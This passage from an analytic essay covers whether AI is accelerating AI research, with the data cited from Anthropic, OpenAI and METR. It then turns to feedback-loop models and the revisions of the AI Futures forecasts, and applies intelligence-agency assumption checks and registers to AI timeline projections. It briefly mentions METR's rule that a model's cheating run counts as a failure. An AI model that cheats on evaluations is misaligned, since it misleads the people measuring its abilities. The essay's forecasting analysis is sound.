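Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR measured one change of pace, which isn't enough to tell whether the pace will change again.

### What the companies have measured

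Most evidence about the loop comes from the companies themselves. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's figure for AI-written code, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart of spending on coding agents from a company report. Cunningham and colleagues collected most of the other figures in the table.

| Measure | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | Under 5% before the preview of Claude Code, 80% in 2026 | Anthropic |
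| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Roughly 8x between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as judges |
| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
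| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs internal coding agents | 100x in six months, as of July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic's staff report | About 4x in the spring of 2026, 12x in October | Staff polls |
| Productivity gain that technical workers report | 1.4x to 2x in early 2026 | METR survey |

These figures measure how much the companies use AI, but not how much faster their research goes. Engineers may merge code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Infobae reports that METR treated the 12x figure as very weak evidence because staff answered informal polls with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Anthropic's test of judgement comes closer to research itself. It compared Claude with human researchers on AI research decisions, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude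 models of 2025.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Yet its *Research acceleration* reported a success rate of only 35% for its agents on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam reads these data as showing that AI can automate only short chunks of research, according to economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion essay *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Both descriptions can be accurate, since a system may complete some tasks of several days while failing most of them.

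METR's assessment of Anthropic is the only outside measurement of the pace itself. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that their 1.9x estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when they include other companies' models. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025, the basis for comparison, may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 20% higher than METR assumed, the 1.9x would become 1.6x.

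Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists at least 1.5x from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and then about 1.7x from the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's 1.9x is higher than the 1.7x mainly because METR included newer, unreleased models, so the three figures should not be read as a rising trend. But METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

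The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, so it had not yet concluded that progress had doubled. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The policy supports her case by counting a pace that the company observes "or expects", but the comparison period may have been slow, which helps Anthropic's case. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI is speeding up research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In his full statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions by saying that the details could help others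 go faster, and promises the company's own analysis within weeks.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues tried to put a number on the loop. They split φ into two parts: how much an extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds to research effort, and how many points better algorithms bring. For the second part they used 6.5 points for each increase of one in the natural logarithm of efficiency. They set λ/β to 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The loop then sustains itself if one extra index point raises research effort by more than

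1 / 6.5 = 0.15, or about 15%

To estimate the actual figure, they noted that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Studies at that time had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. Anthropic's staff later reported a 4x gain, and 4^(1/16) is 1.09, so each point corresponds to a gain of about 9%. The loop's strength is 6.5 × ln 4 / 16, or 0.56. By the formula above, even a loop of this strength would make algorithms improve at least 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI.

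They think the 4x is very likely too high. It also describes only people's own work, which is one part of research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour's weight in research effort equals that share and stays constant, a 4x gain in labour raises effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6x. The loop's strength then falls to 0.19, about a fifth of what it needs to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam similarly concluded that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger.

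However, the 9% is an average over more than a year in which coding agents improved greatly. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, it would now be about 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return has been rising, and the METR note calls their calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

The threshold also depends on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress. At 10x a year, the highest estimate they list, it drops to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. But 10x does not fit the slope of 6.5. With compute growing 4.5x a year, the index would have risen by about 25 points a year, and Epoch measured 15.5. A slope of 4 points, close to what Meta's Llama models imply, does fit and gives a threshold of about 12%. So the conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin.

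METR's report came out seven weeks later and allows a rough check. Since METR ruled out training compute as the cause, better algorithms, broadly defined to include data, must account for the acceleration. If algorithms improved 3x a year and compute grew 4.5x, algorithms supplied about 42% of earlier progress. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, algorithms must have improved about three times as fast as before, or about twice as fast if the true speedup is 1.4x. A loop with a strength of 0.19 adds only about 23%. Either the loop is stronger than that, or Anthropic's staff and experiments grew unusually fast, or the index overstates the gain.

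Compute could still stop the loop from strengthening. If an AI can write the code for any experiment in minutes but the experiment takes a week on scarce chips, further gains in coding hardly help. The gains continue if researchers can run fewer experiments by choosing them better. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier method of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone hardly helps but doubling both does, a shortage of chips will soon limit the gains from AI labour.

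Easy gains may also run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, since many observers think AI has so far reached only the low-hanging fruit. Smith's essay cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. It also gives the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superb within a few years by combining great persistence with broad knowledge.

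Patel's comparison holds best for work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones, in which case Ana's date would come sooner only for software.

### A model that moved by five years

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how much such assumptions can matter. Its first model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI far faster and cheaper than a leading company's best programmers. One of its two methods projected when METR's 80% time horizon would reach a chosen length, then shortened the wait to allow for AI speeding up research. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic chose six weeks, a gap of about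 six doublings, or a year and a half at Ana's pace.

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the code and its documentation. Every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements had wide error bars. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a faster-than-exponential curve, but many such curves fit the data. titotal drew two that closely matched the past. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reached only a few months. titotal also found that there was almost no testing against past data and that the documentation misdescribed the code in places.

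Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it was published. He accepted some of it and changed the model, but disagreed about method and philosophy. titotal thought most of the objections still applied to the new version.

With Lifland's median settings, the December 2025 revision, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), moved the forecast for the superhuman coder to December 2031. The old model had put it in January 2027, or September 2028 if horizons grew exponentially. The project attributes the five-year difference to four changes.

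| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The forecasters say that improvements to their model changed their views more than new evidence did. They tie only 0.6 years of the delay directly to a measurement, because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than they expected. The largest change corrected two mistakes and one optimistic choice. Without the forecasters realising it, the old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast for ever. This sets β to zero in the equation at the start of this section, so ideas never get harder to find and any feedback, however weak, sustains itself.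 A bug also exaggerated how much AI would help before full automation, and the method for filling in those years was too optimistic.

The model's forecast changed more than its users' forecasts did. Lifland, who had already distrusted the first version and put his own median at 2030, moved it to mid-2032 in December. In the new model, fully automating AI research does not always lead to an intelligence explosion. If only the AI's judgement about which experiments to run improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before in the median case. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster instead.

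titotal wanted evidence that the new model matched real data before trusting it, and pointed out that METR's simple exponential had held up for nearly a year while the *AI 2027* curve had not. Since then the best models have risen well above METR's original line as well. By August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from 2030 to November 2027 and Lifland's from mid-2032 to January 2030, both still assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. Lifland's median was then back where it had been before the revision, although his model had changed completely.

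Kokotajlo wants a careful study every six months of how much AI speeds up programmers. He would rather extrapolate those results than time horizons, since they would measure the feedback loop more directly. In December 2025 he worried that by 2027 METR would no longer be able to measure time horizons, and that nobody could then tell steady exponential growth from the start of an explosion.

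## Key assumptions checks and assumption registers

The first AI Futures model assumed for eight months that new ideas never get harder to find, without its developers realising. Intelligence agencies, military planners and government analysts make similar mistakes, and they have developed routines for finding and tracking hidden assumptions.

### The check in four steps

The key assumptions check is one of the "structured analytic techniques" that US intelligence agencies teach, step-by-step methods meant to make analysts' reasoning visible and to counter common biases. The standard account is in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* of 2009. US Army red teams, whose job is to challenge their own side's plans, have nearly the same instructions in *RT Handbook v6*. An analyst or a team spends an hour or two on four steps, preferably at the start of a project:

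1. Write down the current conclusion where everybody can see it.
2. List every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. Ask why each premise must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Keep only the premises that the conclusion cannot do without, and note what would undermine each one.

The second step is the hardest, because people hold many assumptions without noticing them. During the Washington-area sniper attacks of October 2002, investigators worked on the theory that the killer was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide to the method, splits this theory into five assumptions and rates each one. A lone man was highly likely but not certain, and ruling out suspects who weren't white was risky. Witnesses had credibly reported a white van, but the suburbs had more than 70,000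 of them. The killer was a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. A check would have given police a reason not to ignore two men in a blue car, though it could not have identified the pair. The example favours the method, because whoever chose it already knew which assumptions had failed.

Ana concludes that AI models will do month-long software tasks by February 2027. The second step lists the seven premises of a standard extrapolation, and the fourth reduces them to three: the horizons are right, the pace continues, and the test tasks represent real work. The handbook also lists seven questions to ask about an assumption, which the table applies to her claim that horizons will keep doubling every 89 days.

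| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How confident are we? | Moderately, for a few months ahead |
| Why? | The best models since 2024 have kept roughly to this pace, but there are few of them |
| What might undermine it? | A fall in spending, or a slower pace on METR's longer tasks |
| Is it really an uncertainty? | Yes, because serious estimates run from 89 to 207 days |
| Was it truer in the past? | Possibly, if reasoning models gave a one-time boost |
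| Would the conclusion change if it failed? | Yes, at 207 days her date moves to September 2028 |
| Did the check turn up anything new? | METR may be unable to measure the pace at horizons this long |

The fourth answer matters most. It shows that Ana has a range rather than the assumption she wrote down, so the check should lead her to give a range of dates.

### Information, assumptions and judgements

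US intelligence analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions in what they publish. The rule is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. The directive defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts must state an assumption when it is central to an argument or fills an important gap in the information. They must also explain how a wrong assumption would affect the judgement and, where appropriate, name the indicators that would change the judgement.

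By these definitions, METR's records of passes and failures are information, but Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is a judgement because it depends on METR's choice of curve and task lengths. Ana's pace is a linchpin assumption, and METR's rule that a cheating run counts as a failure is an assumption that fills a gap in the information. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also published the horizon under the opposite rule, which is the kind of disclosure called for in the directive.

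The directive also defines words for likelihood. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%, and "unlikely" 20% to 45%. If Ana gave February 2027 a 40% chance, an intelligence analyst would have to call it unlikely, which many readers would take as a reason to ignore it. Giving the number as well avoids this misreading.

Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence reflects the evidence behind that estimate. An analyst could write that there is a roughly even chance of a month-long time horizon by May 2027, then say in a separate sentence that confidence in this estimate is low because METR's measurements are noisy. Readers who see only "low confidence" may think the analyst doubts the event will happen.

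### Assumptions that carry a plan

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when the main assumption behind the Army's plans had just failed. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) describes the method, which starts from a plan rather than a forecast and uses two tests to choose which assumptions to watch. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if it could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime.

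For each assumption that meets both tests, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption weakening or holding. They then look for shaping actions, which are meant to influence whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose a ministry plans to open an AI licensing office in January 2029, and assumes that AI models will not be able to do month-long software tasks before then. The assumption is load-bearing, because if it is wrong, the office will open too late to license the first such models. It is also vulnerable, since even at Ben's slow pace models would reach month-long tasks in September 2028. A signpost might be a public model that can do week-long tasks. The ministry could try to shape events by persuading developers to notify it before releasing stronger models, and it could hedge by drafting interim powers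 now.

The ministry does not need to settle the dispute between Ana and Ben, because both dates fall before its office opens. The difference might matter a great deal to a university choosing its courses for 2027. An assumption can therefore affect a projection without affecting a particular plan, so a list of assumptions can be much shorter once its user knows which decision the list is for.

*Assumptional Analysis*, an article in *Management Science*, describes a related method for identifying and challenging policy assumptions. It builds on the management scholar Richard Mason's proposal that one group defend a plan and another defend a counterplan, both using the same data. Because the data are the same, the groups' disagreement must come from their assumptions.

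### Logs and checklists

In 2012 the UK government cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise after finding that officials had made mistakes about inflation and passenger numbers. A review of government models followed, and in 2015 the Treasury published the *Aqua Book*, its guidance on analytical quality. The guidance sets separate responsibilities for the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst, and whoever checks the work. Analysts should document their assumptions, and many departments do this in an assumptions log. A typical log lists each assumption's source and owner, with ratings for the quality of the evidence and the effect on the result. Assumptions with poor evidence and a large effect get attention first.

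A key assumptions check is usually a single meeting, whereas an assumption register is kept for as long as the model is. When an analyst changes an input, the register should record the old value, the new value and the reason for the change. Someone who takes over the model two years later can then tell which values were chosen deliberately and which were placeholders.

AI assessments already use similar lists. METR's August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 relied on a checklist of statements that OpenAI confirmed, because METR could not observe how the company had trained the model. In the directive's terms, these statements filled gaps in the information. An accurate log would give their source as "company statement, not independently checked" and record how METR's conclusion would change if one were false.

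The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, includes a section on assumptions in each of its scenarios for advanced AI. Readers can compare these sections to see whether two scenarios differ because the technology improves at different speeds or because governments respond differently.

### Whether the techniques improve judgement

US intelligence agencies greatly expanded their use of structured techniques after their failures over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, but they hardly tested them. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND report, Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) interviewed managers and analysts and found that none of their agencies routinely measured how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. Supporters argued that a method has "face validity" if it is designed to counter a known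 mental error and appears to do so, which is a reason to test the method but isn't evidence that it works.

Artner and colleagues report that the few relevant studies had mixed results. In two controlled experiments published by a US military college in 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one and had little effect in the other. A 2004 experiment tested analysis of competing hypotheses, in which people score each piece of evidence against every possible explanation. The method reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional background in intelligence. Research on devil's advocates, people told to argue against the group's view, found that they do not necessarily make anyone re-examine assumptions and sometimes leave a group more confident than before.

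In two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of scenarios reply that intelligence agencies use them to prepare policymakers for several possible futures rather than to predict one. This is a fair reply, but it does not apply to people who read AI scenarios to decide what will probably happen.

In RAND's pilot study of a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the others, though some left key assumptions unclear. This is modest evidence for the techniques, because analysts may choose them when they have more time or a more open question. Considering more outcomes also doesn't show that the analysis was more accurate.

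Later research has been no more favorable. Stephen Coulthart reviewed research on twelve core techniques in 2017 and found the evidence uneven. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami asked intelligence analysts to judge probabilities. Analysts trained in the analysis of competing hypotheses were better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. By contrast, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to sum to one and then averaging across analysts cut the average error by 61%.

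Nearly all of this research concerns other techniques, and none of the studies that Artner and colleagues describe tested the key assumptions check on its own, so they give no good basis for claiming that a list of assumptions makes a projected date more accurate. A better-founded reason to keep a list is that other people can change an assumption and see how the date changes. The experiments suggest having several people estimate the effects of the assumptions separately, averaging their estimates, and getting the opposing view from somebody who holds it.

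*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang et al., 2018) warns that biases come in opposite pairs, so a technique that corrects one can push people into the other. A check that looks only for ways a trend could fail will tend to produce later dates. The AI Futures revision of December 2025 may be an example, since the best AI systems pulled ahead of METR's original trend soon after the revision moved the forecast to a later date. A good check therefore also covers how each assumption could fail in the direction of faster progress.

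### A register for month-long software tasks

An assumption register combines the premises from the key assumptions check, the signposts from assumption-based planning and the running record of a log. The register below covers one projection, that by the end of May 2027 an AI model will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled newcomer one working month (167 hours). The date comes from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of four months.

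| Statement | Evidence | Who disputes it | Effect on the date if false | Linked to | Signpost | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours | METR's runs on 228 tasks | METR's own interval is 5 to 66 hours | Five months later at 5 hours, already past at 66 | 2, 6 | METR retests the model with more long tasks | 31 March 2027 |
| 2. Horizons keep doubling every four months | Record-setting models since 2024 | Ge and colleagues, who fitted a plateau, and people who trust the seven-month record | Four months earlier at 89 days, eleven later at 207, never if horizons level off first | 1, 3, 4, 5 | Epoch's index gains less than 10 points in a year | 31 March 2027 |
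| 3. Compute for training and experiments grows at its recent pace | Anthropic's contracts for the next twelve months | People who point to slowing revenue and scarce memory | Four months later if growth halves in January | 2, 4, 5 | Cloud companies plan to spend less in 2027 than in 2026 | 15 February 2027 |
| 4. AI speeds up AI research as much as it does now | METR's estimate of 1.9x at Anthropic | Naam, Imas and Garicano | Four months later if the speedup ends in January, two weeks earlier if it compounds | 2, 3 | Anthropic's own analysis finds less than 1.4x | 31 January 2027 |
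| 5. No halt lasts more than three months | The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks | People who expect governments or developers to agree on a slowdown | Later by the length of the halt | 2, 3 | A government order or a joint announcement by developers | 31 March 2027, or at any announcement |
| 6. METR's tasks stand for ordinary software work | OpenAI's agents have also improved quickly on real research tasks | Naam, and METR for messier work | Seven to twenty months later | 1 | OpenAI's agents still fail most tasks of four to eight hours | 30 April 2027 |

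The delays in rows 3 and 4 are short because, on this projection, only 133 days of growth remain after 1 January 2027. If compute growth halves and horizon growth slows in proportion, as in the model by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, that remaining growth takes 266 days. If progress instead returns to its old pace, 1.9 times slower, it takes about 253 days. In row 6, Naam's gap between test horizons and real work adds twenty months at this pace, or seven after allowing for METR's use of newcomers.

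The largest delay here comes from the assumption about what the tests represent, although people who argue about AI timelines spend much of their effort on money and chips. That ranking holds only for a milestone this close. At the same pace, AI would reach tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) in July 2028. Halving the growth of compute from January 2027 would delay that date by nineteen months, about the same as the full gap in row 6. Each projection therefore needs its own register, even when the assumptions are the same.

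The links matter when two assumptions fail together. If compute growth halves and the speedup from AI also disappears, the remaining 133 days take 133 × 2 × 1.9, or 505 days, a delay of about a year. Adding the separate delays from rows 3 and 4 gives only a little over eight months. The links can also prevent double counting. Row 3 already includes the slower algorithmic progress that comes from having fewer experiments, so if weaker AI help is a result of scarcer compute, most of the delay it causes is already in row 3's four months.

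Row 2 shows a common problem with signposts. A new horizon from METR would be the obvious one, but the projection has already passed 16 hours, above which METR's measurements became unreliable. Epoch's index is a substitute. At Naam's rate of five points per doubling, a four-month doubling time means a gain of 15 points a year, and a six-month doubling time means 10. This conversion is rough, so a gain of 11 or 12 points should prompt a closer look but wouldn't settle the question.

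At each review, the register's keeper should record which revised assumption changed the forecast date, and by how much. The directive similarly requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from the last one they published and what new information or reasoning changed it. After a few reviews, a forecaster could sort the revisions by cause, as the Congressional Budget Office does with revisions to its deficit projections.

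### Lists that never end

It is easy to add assumptions to a list, and software makes it easier. According to the online guide, the security analyst Scott Roberts had GPT-4 run a key assumptions check on a finished report about North Korean IT workers. It produced about 30 assumptions of "varying quality". GPT-4 could not process the whole report at once, so the program worked through it in sections and often listed claims as assumptions when the report gave evidence for them elsewhere. Current models can read much longer documents, which should reduce that error, but they can also write much longer lists.

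Under Dewar's tests, an assumption belongs in the register only if its failure would change a decision and could plausibly happen within the planning period. Assuming 170 hours in a working month instead of 167 moves the May date by three days, so that assumption needs no row. An analyst could leave out any assumption that would move the date by less than two months, because uncertainty about the starting horizon alone could move it by five. Ten omitted errors of two weeks each would add up to almost five months if they all moved the date in the same direction, so an analyst who suspects this can group them in one row.

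### Assumptions that nobody writes down

A register lists only the assumptions that someone noticed. The six rows above also depend on two unlisted assumptions, that human working time will remain a sensible measure of difficulty for an AI and that METR will have access to the strongest models. If developers kept their best models private, METR's chart might not show the ability by the projected date even though it existed.

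More careful thinking by the same people may not solve this, because they overlook the assumptions they share. titotal found problems in the AI Futures model by reading the code and comparing it with the documentation, which is different from asking the forecasters what they assumed. Outsiders can also follow Mason and write the opposite forecast. If Ben had to defend February 2027 from METR's data, and Ana had to defend September 2028, each would need premises the other had never had to state. The exercise still wouldn't challenge an assumption they both share.

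### The look of rigour

A harsher objection is that listing assumptions can be a ritual. In his 2016 *Terence's Stuff* column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Terence Speed describes his irritation when someone tells him that his analysis assumes this or that. He replies that he simply did the analysis, and can explain why he thought it might help and why it did. He traces this attitude to the statistician John Tukey, who was impatient with procedures that promised "sanctification and certain truth". Tukey's point was that an assumption can be false without doing much harm.

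This is a good defence of methods with a track record, such as Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs. Somebody who extends a trend on that basis should publish the method's past errors instead of a list of premises. The defence is weaker for a month-long horizon, because no AI had reached one when people began to project it, so there is no record of success at that length.

Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if they become "box-checking exercises". An analyst can test a register by giving it to somebody who rejects one of the rows and asking them for the new date. If Ben can replace four months with 207 days in row 2 and get April 2028 without asking anybody, the register is useful. If the effect column contains only words such as "significant", he can't work out the date, and the register has added little.

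## How published assessments separate trends from assumptions

Few ministers will open an assumption register, so they rely on assessments by expert groups, which have to fit the same trends and assumptions into a few pages. In section 1.3 of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues consider what AI may be able to do by 2030. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, and the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers five to British officials. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the institute's own tests of more than 30 AI systems. The newest assessment is the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published in July. The UN created this panel of 40 scientists to give all governments the same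 evidence, and the United Nations (2026) expects a comprehensive report in 2027.

All five groups describe past trends carefully somewhere in their work, and most state the conditions under which the trends would continue. Their summaries tend to leave out a condition or a date.

### Conditions, causes and gaps

Bengio and colleagues attach a condition to nearly every projection in their main text. Compute for the largest models has grown about 5x a year, and if that continues until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much as today. AI models succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and if that task length keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach several days by 2030. Bengio and colleagues also note that an 80% success rate is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions, and that the test tasks don't involve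 the incomplete information or coordination with others found in real projects.

Their passage on investment traces the consequences of one assumption. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in computing resources, and the next generation may cost $1 billion to $10 billion, but many companies are struggling to adopt AI successfully. If the investments fail to earn revenue, developers may cut spending sharply. Compute would then grow much more slowly than 5x a year, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. The passage gives no size or date for this slowdown. Better algorithms may not make up for it, because developing them may also require compute for experiments.

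Published assessments report probabilities for the assumption that AI will speed up its own development. A pilot study asked forecasters how likely it was that six years of AI progress, as much as from 2018 to 2024, would soon happen in two. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records. The estimate rose to 18% on the condition that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. This must be the superforecasters' figure, because the experts started at 20%. METR's estimate of a 1.9x speed-up at Anthropic is well short of the threefold speed-up in the forecasting question.

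Readers can learn from forecasts this specific when they turn out to be wrong. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI put the best score in 2026 at 88% on the test's first three tiers, which include much harder problems. This is a reason to suspect that the same experts' other dates are also too late.

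Bengio and colleagues also list three gaps in the evidence. Researchers can't reliably predict when AI will gain a particular ability, or what a benchmark score means for real work. They know little about whether power, chips, capital and training data can keep pace, and have hardly any measurements of how much AI speeds up its own development. The most disputed premises concern these gaps, so the list is a guide to what to watch. The second gap is also a reason for caution about a heading a few pages earlier that describes exponential growth in the inputs until 2030 as "technically feasible".

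Hobbs and colleagues report benchmark results in one part of their paper and discuss in separate parts which trends may not last and which inputs may run short. They describe scaling laws as "consistent trends observed from past data, not immutable rules". They also give each scenario a historical analogue to show the curve it assumes. The analogues are passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960; antibiotics, whose discovery slowed after the 1960s; Moore's law, which continued for decades; and DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially.

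The causes they give for each scenario are less convincing. They suggest progress could stall because of diminishing returns, scarce inputs, a large drop in investment or a lack of major algorithmic breakthroughs. One of these alone would probably not be enough, since gains elsewhere can compensate. If spending levels off but algorithms keep improving, progress slows but doesn't stop.

The UK AI Security Institute mostly reports what it observed, so it has less need to separate trends from assumptions. It normally ran each task ten times per model. In late 2023 the best models succeeded on fewer than 5% of software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded on more than 40%. The institute tells readers not to treat its report as a forecast. Outsiders can't repeat the most sensitive tests, because the institute keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent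 misuse.

The list of possible trajectories from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the hardest to use. The panel expects larger models and early agents in the short term, and self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology" in the long term. It gives no dates, conditions or probabilities for these. Its medium-term list mixes things developers may produce anyway, such as networks of agents, with things governments would have to bring about, such as "established governance frameworks".

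The panel also writes that a "double shortage" of energy and good data hampers steady progress. Bengio co-chairs the panel, but five months earlier he and his co-authors had judged that a lack of energy would probably not stop compute from growing this decade. Both statements can be true if the shortage slows progress without stopping it, but a government that receives both documents has to guess that this is what the writers mean.

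### Figures that disagree

Bengio and colleagues state their conditions more carefully than their numbers. They write in the key messages that compute for the largest models "could grow 125-fold by 2030", but they put the rise at roughly 3,000-fold in the main text and at 10,000-fold since GPT-4 in a technical supplement. Growth of 5x a year would produce a 125-fold increase in three years and a 3,125-fold increase in five, but they neither derive the 125 figure nor cite a source for it, so its match with three years of growth may be a coincidence. Over five years, 125-fold growth would be 2.6x a year, about half the past rate.

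Whether the 3,000-fold rise is feasible depends on which model they count as today's largest, and they don't name it. They note that the largest runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the largest run of 2030 would use about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is close to the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch, in 2024, judged probably feasible. Starting from Grok 4, which Epoch puts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would use 1.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Epoch estimated that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 GW of power, so this larger run would need about 47 GW if power rises in proportion to compute. That is about three times the top of the 4 to 16 GW range that they themselves give for the largest run of 2030.

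Their advice to policymakers contains a clearer error. They write that if algorithmic efficiency keeps improving "at the upper bound of current estimates", developers could match today's capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. The upper bound is 6x a year, which would cut the compute 100-fold in just over two and a half years and about 1,300-fold (6^4) in four. A 10- to 100-fold saving over four years needs gains of only 1.8x to 3.2x a year, in the lower part of the range.

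The mistake could matter to a regulator. Suppose a law covers every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An official who trusts the stated worst case would expect developers in 2030 to need 10^24 FLOP to match a model at that threshold. At the true upper bound, they would need only about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, so a threshold lowered to 10^24 would not cover the new model.

The supplement also reports that the best models have a horizon of about 2.5 hours at 50% success and 20 to 30 minutes at 80%, and that their success rate falls below 25% at four hours. METR's curve through the two horizons gives about 40% at four hours. The lower figure may come from raw results rather than from the curve, but the supplement doesn't explain the difference.

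Even a correct projection can be vague about its date. If models could do 30-minute tasks at the start of 2026 and task length doubles every seven months, it will reach 58 hours in January 2030 and 190 hours by the end of that year. "By 2030" can therefore mean a week and a half of work or more than a month. The same trend could produce both the "multiple days" that Bengio and colleagues write when they extend it and the month-long tasks in the OECD scenario for continued progress, which they print a few pages later.

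The measured pace also depends on the starting date. The Government Office for Science reports that METR's 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold rise that implies a doubling every 93 days. But METR gives GPT-4, released in March 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so the best models had hardly improved in the year before the comparison begins. Counting from GPT-4 gives a doubling every 138 days. The office sensibly warns that the measure covers particular tasks at partial reliability, but an official who extends its two figures will adopt Ana's pace without knowing that an earlier starting date gives a slower one.

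### What a summary leaves out

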